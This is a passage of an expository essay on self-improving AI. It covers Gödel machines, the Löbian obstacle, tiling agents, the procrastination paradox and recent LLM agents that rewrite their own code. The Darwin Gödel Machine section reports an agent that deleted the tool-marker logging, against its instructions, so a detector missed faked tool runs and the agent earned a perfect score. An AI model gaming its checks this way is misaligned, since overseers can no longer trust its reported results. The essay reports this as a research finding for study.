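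People also adopt changes for which they have no proof in any theory. An engineer may install a new pump controller because it has worked in a thousand trials. Schmidhuber's design can accommodate much of this. Utility is an expected value, the axioms can include probabilities, and the machine may prove that an experiment is worth running. After the trials, it could prove that the new controller has the higher expected utility, given its axioms and the results. This works less well when the uncertainty concerns mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every sentence that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so it does not let a reasoner be 99% sure of one. An engineer who is nearly certain that ZFC is consistent can act on that belief, but the machine has no obvious way to represent it.

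Schmidhuber's reply holds only as a point about guarantees. When the benefit of a change is undecidable, people can be no more certain of it than the machine can. But they can still make the change without proof, and although they are often wrong, it may turn out well.

### Why target theorems are hard to prove

Even changes that seem obviously good can be hard for the machine to prove worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, trace one difficulty to the right-hand side of the target theorem. If the old machine carries on, it will adopt any rewrite for which it finds a proof. If T were inconsistent, it would prove a target theorem for every rewrite, and the old machine might adopt the best one. T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this out and therefore cannot prove that the new code would do better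 than the old machine.

The proof is blocked by the possibility that T is inconsistent and the machine benefits from this by luck. Someone who trusts T would dismiss that possibility. The optimality theorem excludes it by assuming that T is consistent, but the machine cannot use that assumption in its own proofs.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine makes any change that provably does no harm. The difficulty remains, because to be provably at least as good as the old machine, the new code would have to match even the luckiest rewrite the old machine might adopt.

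Fallenstein and Soares argue that their method of justifying rewrites breaks down here, but they don't prove that a Gödel machine can never prove a target theorem. Some cases avoid the problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever brings the maximum reward at every step, but the initial solver spends a long time on preparations that bring none. New code that starts pressing at once collects the maximum total reward. No later version of the old machine could collect as much, so the proof need not mention consistency.

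His supermarket example is harder to assess. An agent with an empty fridge has half an hour before the shops close, and he expects it to prove easily that it should leave now and work out the details of the route later. T can prove by calculation what happens in that half hour. But the agent would keep searching for rewrites afterwards whether it went or stayed at home, so a full proof would also have to compare what happens later in each case.

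A post on an internet forum describes a related problem with improving the proof searcher itself. It imagines a simple Gödel machine that spends half its time examining pairs, each consisting of a new program and a purported proof that the program is better, and then turns to its task. The proposed new version checks proofs more efficiently and so gets through more pairs. The natural reason to call this an improvement is that the new version will adopt only further rewrites it has proved to be good. To use this reason, the machine would need the general principle that if T proves that a rewrite is an improvement, then the rewrite is an improvement. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of this principle only if it already proves that the specific rewrite is an improvement.

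The post concludes that any substantial improvement a Gödel machine made to itself would need a justification other than the intuitive one, so the intuition is no evidence that the machine could prove the improvement justified. It does not conclude that the machine never improves itself. The argument is informal. Its author believed that a formal version would work but found it very difficult and not very enlightening.

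A reader asked about new code that is the same program running twice as fast. The author replied that the machine could adopt it if it could prove that its task solver always benefits from more time. The machine would also have to commit to spending less time on proof search, so that it would not reach rewrites it had not examined. This would make it about twice as fast, but would not produce the series of gains in which each faster searcher finds a still faster one.

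Schmidhuber gives almost the same example but draws the opposite conclusion. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a proof-searcher subroutine is worth the short time needed to install the faster version. However, if T proves false target theorems, a faster searcher also reaches bad rewrites sooner. The doubling is therefore an obvious gain to someone who trusts T, but the machine still needs some other argument for it.

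### Systems that test instead of proving

Several recent systems named after Gödel modify themselves without requiring a proof first. They are coding or reasoning agents built around a large language model, and they edit the program around the model, including its prompts, tools and order of work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation of the original idea was elusive until such agents arrived.

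*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in removing fixed rules. Its agent reads its own code in memory, edits it while running, and measures its performance on validation problems. The language model then decides whether to keep the change, undo it or try something else. It can keep an edit without a proof or a minimum score. The agent began with a simple policy that prompts the model to reason step by step, and made six separate attempts to improve itself on each benchmark, with at most 30 rounds per attempt.

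Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on the mathematics benchmark MGSM. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of them, and 14 ended with a worse policy than the initial one. Another 4 stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself. A Gödel machine would have had to prove that such an edit was useful before making it.

An unrestricted version of the agent scored far higher, for example 90.6% on MGSM instead of 64.2%. Yin and colleagues found that this was mainly because it called on stronger models such as GPT-4o. The set-up didn't forbid this, and they count it as a sign of the agent's potential, but much of the higher score comes from the ability of other models rather than a better design.

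*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants but always giving every agent some chance. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a code base, even if it scores lower than its parent.

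This leniency helped in the experiments. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, included two drops in score. In comparison runs that always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, since its target theorem covers the whole future, but it would first have to prove that the loss was worthwhile.

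The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is a close relative. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it uses the version with the best benchmark results to make the next change. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports SICA's scores.

| System | Benchmark | Start | Best or final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | DROP, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 64.2 | 80.9 |
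| Gödel Agent | MGSM, mathematics in several languages | 28.0% | 64.2% |
| Gödel Agent | MMLU, questions from many subjects | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Gödel Agent | GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.2% | 34.9% |
| SICA | Subset of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Subset of SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, programming in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

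The scores can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems used different models and sets of problems. On MMLU and GPQA, the 95% confidence intervals for Gödel Agent's start and end scores overlap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains look more robust, because they partly carried over to conditions the system had not been selected for. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5%.

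Zhang and colleagues also report a clear case of gaming. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not, and they set the system to eliminate this fault. Their detector relied on markers that the program inserted whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had faked a run. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, against its instructions, and the detector found nothing although the fault remained. That agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, while another agent that had made real progress scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents, and saw more gaming when they did not.

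A Gödel machine could game the detector in the same way if its utility function were the detector's score. Removing the markers would then increase its utility, and the machine could quite possibly prove this. A proof that a change increases utility doesn't show that the utility function captures what the designers wanted.

### Successors of 2025 and 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, dispute this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). They found that an agent's benchmark score does not always match its potential for self-improvement, so their system judges an agent by the scores of its descendants. It reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that a later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, scored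 78.3% on a set of the same name and 93.3% on Polyglot, with a different language model.

Judging an agent by its descendants takes into account the value of later rewrites, which the target theorem includes but a single benchmark score leaves out. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, access to the true value of their measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. This does not avoid undecidability, because the true value depends on all the descendants an agent could have, and the system only estimates it from the few it has produced and tested.

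*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that has an explicit error limit. The designer chooses a total risk, say 5%, and divides it among all future candidate changes. The first may get 2.5%, the second about 0.8%, and so on, with the shares never totalling more than 5%. The system adopts a candidate only if fresh test data favour it strongly enough to keep the risk of error within its share. If each test is valid, the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

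In simulations with a numerical program, a cruder rule adopted every candidate that did better on eight test problems. With one error tolerance, 76.5% of runs under this rule included at least one change that was not an improvement. In a short demonstration with an image classifier, the statistical rule accepted one candidate and rejected the next.

"Improvement" here means a higher average score on a fixed distribution of problems. Wu and colleagues don't claim global optimality or anything about the rest of the system's future. They also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of spent risk out of reach of the code under test, and changing any of these needs a separate argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise keeps its archive and parent selection fixed. Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite even its proof searcher, because a target theorem would cover the consequences of doing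 so.

### What the tests settle

The incompleteness theorems limit what T proves. These systems do not require a proof in T, so they neither refute nor evade the theorems. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes their gains as coming "without proof obligations". The systems act on sentences such as "this version solved 100 of these 200 problems", which report a finite calculation and are never undecidable. The claim that the version will do better than its predecessor on all future problems, or that it will never do harm, may be provable, refutable or undecidable in T, and the scores do not show which.

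The results also do not show that undecidability would have made a Gödel machine miss these improvements. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's useful changes let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Whether this helps depends on how a particular language model behaves, and nobody has axioms that describe such a model well enough to reason about it. Zhang and colleagues gave up proof for this practical reason. The rising scores show that an agent can benefit from changes it has not proved to be good, which counts against the stronger reading of Schmidhuber's reply about humans.

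An agent that relies on tests follows much the same rule as one that adopts any rewrite unless a limited search finds a proof of harm. It would adopt the harmless rewrite of the plant's code, but it would also adopt one that opens the valves the day after the test ends.

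## A successor that reasons by the same rules

A test shows how a successor behaves only during the test, while a proof can cover everything the successor will ever do. If the successor acts only on proofs, a simple argument that it will behave well is that it takes an action only after proving that the action is good, and whatever it proves is true. The agent can establish the first half of this argument by reading the successor's code. But if both reason in the same consistent theory T, Löb's theorem implies that the agent cannot prove the second half.

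Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the paper as an early draft, explains that "tiling" agents approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

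### What the parent can prove

Suppose the agent that runs the chemical plant moves a valve only after finding a proof in T that the move is good, meaning that it keeps the plant dry. Its designers offer it a successor with the same rule and theory but a faster proof search. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove in T that if the successor makes a move, then T proves the move to be good. But to approve the successor, the parent needs to prove that if the successor makes a move, the move is good.

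To infer that a move is good from T's proof that it is good, the parent needs part of the soundness schema, namely the sentence "if T proves that this move is good, then it is good" for every move the successor might make. But T proves such a sentence only for moves that it already proves to be good.

*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* lists a "Vingean principle" among the things a self-modifying agent needs: a parent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. A parent that had to work out each of the successor's moves in advance and prove it good would be doing all the successor's reasoning itself, and there would be little point in building the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a later paper on this kind of reasoning, called "Vingean reflection".

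An ordinary successor can be in the same logical position as the rewrite with the flooding routine. Suppose that opening valve 3 floods the plant, that T proves this, and that the successor's only decision is whether to open valve 3. It opens the valve if it finds a proof in T that doing so is good. Such a proof exists if and only if T is inconsistent. Under the same assumption about T as before, the successor is safe, but its safety is undecidable in T. A designer could delete the flooding routine from the rewrite, but the successor's proof search is part of how it makes decisions.

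The gap also appears when the second agent only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in T. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence on which the machine may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, so it can conclude that T proves the sentence, but not that the sentence is true. Before acting, the machine has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine cannot act.

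### Löb's theorem, line by line

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
3. T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

The proof also uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed in the same way as Gödel's sentence. T proves that L holds if and only if □L → φ, so L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The proof then assumes that T proves the assurance □φ → φ for some particular φ.

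| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | One half of the equivalence for L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Fact 1, line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Fact 2, line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Fact 2, line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact 3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumed assurance |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | The other half of the equivalence, line 8 |
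| 10 | □L | Fact 1, line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false. Line 7 is the inference the parent wants to make about its successor, from "T proves the move good" to "the move is good". Once T has line 7 for a move, four more lines prove that the move is good, whatever the move is. If T had line 7 for opening valve 3, T would prove that opening the valve is good. T also proves that opening it floods the plant, so T would be inconsistent.

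The argument relies only on the three facts about formal proofs, so it applies to any notion that obeys them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies it to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which describe ideal reasoners. The logics of knowledge satisfy all three facts and also assume that whatever a reasoner knows is true, which is line 7. If such a reasoner could form the sentence L, it would know every sentence, including the false ones. Keeping sentences like L out of the language avoids the contradiction, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents should allow them because people can form them.

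### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

A designer who trusts T might let the agent act on □φ as well as on φ. The agent could then open a valve once it had proved that T proves the move good, without inferring φ itself. Weaver observes that this solves the problem of the assistant.

It also helps with a similar problem about memory. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of an agent that is running out of storage, so it proves an important sentence φ and writes φ in a notebook. A week later, it can infer from the entry that it once proved φ, but not that φ is true. If the agent may act on □φ ("φ is provable"), □□φ and so on, the extra boxes make no difference.

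The original obstacle remains. A successor that follows this relaxed rule acts when it has a proof of "the move is good" with any number of boxes in front. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that some number of boxes is enough, but not which number. To act, the parent itself needs a proof with a specific number of boxes, and it cannot get that from "for some number of boxes" without the soundness schema.

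Defining the permission in terms of itself fails more badly. Suppose a move counts as acceptable if it is good or if T proves it acceptable. Logicians can construct a formula with this property. T proves, directly from the definition, that if T proves a move acceptable, then the move is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the move acceptable, and so it is acceptable by definition. This argument doesn't depend on what the move does, so it applies to every move, including opening valve 3.

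### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares study the obstacle in a small model where an agent makes one observation and takes one action. A fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, may propose something better, but it must supply a proof in T that its proposal has at least the expected utility of the default. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the agent carries out the proposal, and otherwise it takes the default action. If T is sound, the agent does at least as well as its fallback whatever the suggester proposes, so the suggester can be a very capable program that nobody fully trusts.

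In this model a rewrite is an action like any other. Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester. To prove that this is at least as good as the default, it can proceed in two steps:

- The new fallback policy does at least as well as the old one. This is a claim about the world, and we can suppose that T proves it.
- The successor does at least as well as its own fallback policy. By reading the code, T proves that the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good. In the first case there is nothing more to show. In the second, the inference from "provably as good" to "as good" requires the soundness schema.

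The designers used this argument to justify building the first agent. They could use it because they believe that T is sound, but the agent cannot use it about its successor.

Adding the missing sentences to T would not help either. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares remark that this would make the new fallback the worst of all possible policies.

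The Gödel machine has almost the same design, but by default it keeps searching for rewrites, which adds the difficulty about an inconsistent machine's luck.

### Seven rewrites and what each one costs

The parent can prove its successor's theory sound if that theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on, so each theory proves the previous one sound. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer use this argument. All these theories are consistent if one accepts ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

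A designer could start from T₁₀₀₀ and get a thousand rewrites. The designer could also combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one, which proves each of them sound. But an agent that reasoned in the combined theory would have to pick one of them for its successor, say the millionth, which leaves only finitely many further rewrites. The *Walkthrough* explains that extending the construction further into the infinite does not help, because the theories are labeled by ordinal numbers and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

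Later successors are also mathematically weaker. Goodstein sequences show how much weaker if we start the construction from PA instead of ZFC. To form one, we write a number in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. Then we write that term in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps rising for an immense number of steps before it falls to 0.

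For each number n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0. PA also proves that, for every n, PA has such a proof. But PA does not prove that for every n, the sequence reaches 0. The next theory in the chain proves this in one step, because its axioms include "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". So a parent that reasons in this theory can prove that the Goodstein code from the earlier example completes every task, but a successor that reasons in PA cannot.

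The *Walkthrough* makes the same point with a game about cutting the heads off a hydra, and attributes the gain to knowing that PA is consistent. Consistency alone would not justify the step, because a consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever. The parent needs to know that any program PA proves will halt does halt.

An agent that acts only on proofs can prove fewer of its options good when its theory is weaker, so each successor may turn down useful actions that its parent would have taken.

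### A button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares also describe what happens when an agent trusts its successors too much. In their example, the agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button, which is its fallback action, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

Suppose the agent can assume that whatever its later versions prove is true. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is just as good. Such a proof would be correct, so the button would get pressed either way, and waiting now is as good as pressing it. The agent therefore waits, but every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

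The argument that leads to the bad decision uses only the agent's confidence in the next version. It works when the agent reasons in a single theory that proves its own soundness, and any such theory is inconsistent. But it also works in some consistent systems, so inconsistency isn't required for the bad decision. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem that if each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. This means that none of them is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

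The button example shows how the proof works. Suppose agent n reasons in the nth theory and waits exactly when that theory proves that a later agent presses the button. The nth theory can prove that the next agent either presses or has a proof that a later agent will. Because it also proves the next theory sound, it proves that some agent after n presses in either case. So agent n waits, and by the same argument so does every other agent. Nobody presses the button, and every theory in the series has proved a false sentence.

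With ZFC, the agent does press the button. It cannot prove that its next version's proofs are right, so it finds no proof that waiting is as good as pressing, and it falls back on its default, which is to press. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest viewing the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The agent acts now because it cannot approve an identical successor, so any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

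The good outcome depends on the default, though. If the default were to wait, the agent in ZFC would propose pressing, which it can easily prove is at least as good. But an agent whose suggester never proposed pressing would wait forever, even if it could prove that pressing was at least as good.

The descending chain avoids the paradox because it ends. An agent that starts in T₇ could put off pressing the button seven times, but the version that reasons in T₀ would then press it. A reply to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argues more generally that the paradox can arise only if the line of successors has no end, so a finite universe, or a countdown that the first agent builds in, guarantees that someone presses the button. The reply also doubts that the paradox shows a problem that needs solving. However, a built-in countdown limits how many rewrites the agent can justify,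 just as starting in T₇ does. A larger limit allows more rewrites but also a longer delay.

### Theories that never run out

An agent meant to be able to rewrite itself without limit needs an infinite series of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each of which supports enough confidence in the next. The obvious construction, in which each Uₙ consists of PA and axioms stating that Uₙ₊₁ is sound, makes U₀ inconsistent. Because all these theories have the same form, U₀ can prove that raising every index by 1 turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁. U₁ therefore proves everything that U₀ proves. Since U₀ also has an axiom stating that what U₁ proves is true, U₀ proves its own soundness and is inconsistent.

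Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper repairs this by adding a condition. Call a number clean if it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The axioms of Uₙ now state that Uₙ₊₁ is sound if n is clean. If ZFC is consistent, every number is clean, and PA can prove this for any particular number, so each theory still proves the next one sound. But U₀ cannot prove that all numbers are clean, so it can no longer prove that raising every index in a proof gives another proof.

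The theories are now consistent, but they are not sound. U₀ proves that if all numbers were clean, the earlier contradiction would follow. It therefore proves that some number is not clean, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent, which is false if these theories work as intended. An agent that used them would also put off pressing the button forever. *The Procrastination Paradox* shows that some false theorem is unavoidable as long as each theory proves the full soundness of the next.

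Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses a weaker condition. Its Uₙ adds only one axiom to PA, "if n is clean, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". Consistency is enough for step-checkable safety properties, such as "the plant never floods", because a consistent theory never proves a false one. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it also proves that any such property is true if Uₙ₊₁ proves it.

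A parent that reasons in U₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in U₁ and acts only on proofs that the plant will never flood. That successor can approve one that reasons in U₂, and so on indefinitely.

Fallenstein proves that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. The argument begins inside ZFC, with the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number is not clean, and we can call the smallest one n. The added axiom of Uₙ has no effect, so Uₙ proves the same theorems as PA. Uₙ₋₁ therefore amounts to PA with Con(PA), Uₙ₋₂ amounts to PA with Con(Uₙ₋₁), and so on back to U₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

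Suppose U₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction by a finite calculation and would then prove Con(ZFC), which by the second incompleteness theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, U₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if Uₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Uₙ would prove both that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. The theories are therefore sound, since the only axiom each adds to PA is the consistency of the next theory, which is true.

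Each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before, because Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and Uₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But none is weaker than PA, and Fallenstein also shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. The agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely, losing at least one theorem each time.

These theories avoid the procrastination paradox because "someone eventually presses the button" is not step-checkable. No finite stretch of waiting refutes it, so the consistency of Uₙ₊₁ gives an agent in Uₙ no reason to believe a proof of it. The goal "someone presses the button before noon" is step-checkable, and an agent can safely leave it to a successor because the last version before noon must press the button itself.

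Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to some comparisons of utility. They assume that later rewards count for less, according to fixed, computable factors that add up to a finite total, so the most an agent could still earn after any given time is known. The claim that the new code earns at least as much as the fallback then means that, for any two cut-off times, the new code's earnings up to the first, plus the most it could earn afterwards, are at least the fallback's earnings up to the second. If the rewards are computable fractions, each such comparison is a finite calculation, so the claim is step-checkable. An agent can then approve successors for being useful as well as harmless.

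### Keeping the same theory

Even with this series, the agent has to change its theory at every rewrite. *Vingean Reflection* points out the odd result that an agent with a strict safety requirement could not approve leaving its own code as it is. Without a series like this, it might have to shut itself down because it could not prove that it would be safe in the future.

Another construction in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, parametric polymorphism, lets an agent and its successors all use the same theory. The theory includes a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. One axiom states that if κ is positive and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its parent can therefore conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, as long as κ is positive. The theory's axioms can be true whatever number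 κ stands for, so someone outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like and conclude that the agent is safe for that many steps. The *Walkthrough* says it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that believed the theory, and regards the construction as more a technical victory than a design.

In special cases, agents that share an ordinary theory need no such device. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a game for an endless line of agents that all reason in PA. Each agent may quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or continue, which earns the next agent's payoff plus a small bonus that halves at every step. Every agent does best if they all continue. Each agent goes through a list of claims of the form "this action earns at least this much" and takes the action in the first claim it can prove.

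Suppose the next agent's list begins with a false claim about exploding. If PA were inconsistent, the next agent would prove this claim and explode. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so the current agent cannot prove that continuing is worthwhile. It therefore quits, even though the next agent would not have exploded.

But suppose every list begins with a suitable claim about continuing. If PA proves that all agents continue, then each agent can prove its first claim, so they all continue. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that all agents continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that blocks the general argument, PA proves that they all continue. This proof works only because of the order of the lists, and *A simple model of the Löbstacle* concludes that such arguments are not a robust foundation for approving successors.

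### Is this only the halting problem?

The obstacle may look like the halting problem, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists as related work alongside Rice's theorem. In an online discussion, a researcher who worked on program analysis objected that engineers routinely prove facts about programs despite such theorems. They write programs that are easy to reason about, and an agent could choose its rewrites the same way. For instance, it could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between groups, and check that none leads to harm.

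The Löbian obstacle arises even for the successor that should be easiest to approve, an exact copy of the parent. A short argument shows that the copy is safe, and a slightly stronger theory can carry it out, but the parent can't because it lacks one premise, that its own theory T is sound. This is a different difficulty from the fact that some safe rewrites have no proof. The halting problem shows that no program judges every program correctly, but an agent might still be able to judge all the programs it cares about.

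Direct analysis of the code avoids the obstacle when the successor's behaviour is simple enough. It is harder to see how this would work for a successor that designs its own successors. A defender of the research asked how the first agent in a line could vouch for the millionth, whose code nobody has written and whose design the first agent might not understand. The only workable argument seemed to be that each generation approves only safe successors, and that argument relies on the soundness of T.

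Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in a footnote that they do not claim the obstacle would prevent anyone from building advanced AI, though some readers have taken them to. The obstacle arises for an agent that requires a proof in its own theory before every rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares say that an agent that reasons about the world purely by logic is unrealistic, but they expect a self-improving agent to use logic when it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. They also expect similar difficulties elsewhere, because a system that replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle procrastinated in almost the same way.

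How much the obstacle matters therefore depends on how much confidence an agent needs. The defender in the online discussion imagined a person, running as a computer program, who makes billions of small changes to their own mind. If each change had one chance in a million of doing serious damage, a billion changes would cause about a thousand disasters. The defender thought that careful informal reasoning could not give enough confidence, and knew of no method other than formal proof that could. The critic found the argument too abstract and asked for a concrete system that runs into the obstacle. The defender could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI that rewrites itself. The coding agents that now edit themselves are not examples either, because they never look for a proof.

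## An agent that adds an axiom it cannot prove

If the plant's agent cannot prove Con(T), its designers could give it Con(T) as an axiom. The agent can then prove in the enlarged theory, T + Con(T), that the rewrite with the flooding routine is safe, so it adopts the rewrite and saves the energy. But the second incompleteness theorem also applies to T + Con(T). If the next rewrite contains a routine that searches for a contradiction in T + Con(T), the agent again cannot prove that the rewrite is safe.

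The agent's theory, T, is part of its code, so an agent that adds an axiom to T modifies its own code. If it acts only on proofs in T, it must first prove in T that the larger theory is a good one to act on. It cannot prove that even an exact copy of itself is safe, let alone a version that also relies on an axiom T does not prove.

### Why consistency does not pick the right axiom

One might argue that the new axiom can do no harm. If T is inconsistent, it already proves every sentence, so another axiom makes nothing worse. If T is consistent, the new axiom is true.

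Adding a true axiom can make a consistent theory T inconsistent if T already has a false theorem. Suppose T is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, so Con(T) is true. But T proves its own inconsistency, so T + Con(T) proves both Con(T) and its negation.

If T + Con(T) is consistent, an agent reasoning in T cannot prove that adding Con(T) preserves consistency. Suppose T proved "if T is consistent, then T + Con(T) is consistent". Then T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency and so would be inconsistent.

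T does have such a proof for the opposite axiom, the denial of Con(T). If adding this denial to T led to a contradiction, T would prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do. T can reproduce this argument, so it proves that if T is consistent, it remains consistent with the denial added. An agent that could add any axiom that provably preserves consistency could therefore add the denial, which is false, but not Con(T), which is true. It would then turn down the harmless rewrite and approve the stuck code described earlier, because the new theory proves that the code will eventually find the proof in T of 0 = 1 that it is waiting for.

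PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent proves both that it has a proof of 0 = 1 and that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves that it is unsound. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* points to this warning sign. An agent could refuse to use any theory in which it found a proof of the theory's own unsoundness, but this would not catch every false axiom. If ZFC is consistent, the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent is false, but PA with that axiom does not prove its own inconsistency.

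### Adding axioms without end

An agent that trusts T has a reason to keep adding axioms. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel argued that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty that certain axioms are correct and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Someone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

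We can add Con(ZFC) to ZFC, then add the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, we can combine all these theories into one and add the statement that the combined theory is consistent. Ordinal numbers count the steps. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, and so on.

Turing (1939) studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998), he meant them as a way to overcome incompleteness. He proved that for every true sentence of the form "this program never halts", some such sequence reaches a theory that proves it by step ω + 1. Every true claim that a rewrite never does harm would therefore have a proof in one of these theories.

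The result depends on how one describes the theories. *Progressions of theories*, a message on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, reduces Turing's argument to a single step. The argument uses a program P that never halts and a second program that lists the axioms of T one by one, running P for one more step after each axiom. If P ever halts, the second program adds 0 = 1 to the list.

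Since P never halts, the list contains exactly the axioms of T. PA proves that the sentence "no contradiction follows from the axioms on this list" implies that P never halts, because if P halted, 0 = 1 would be on the list. So if we add this sentence to T as an axiom, the new theory proves that P never halts.

The added axiom expresses the consistency of T, but the agent can know this only if it knows that the list contains only the axioms of T, and hence that P never halts. If the agent guesses that P never halts and is wrong, the new axiom is false and the new theory is inconsistent. Turing's construction uses the same technique at step ω, where a description of the combined theory has to include a program that generates all the earlier theories.

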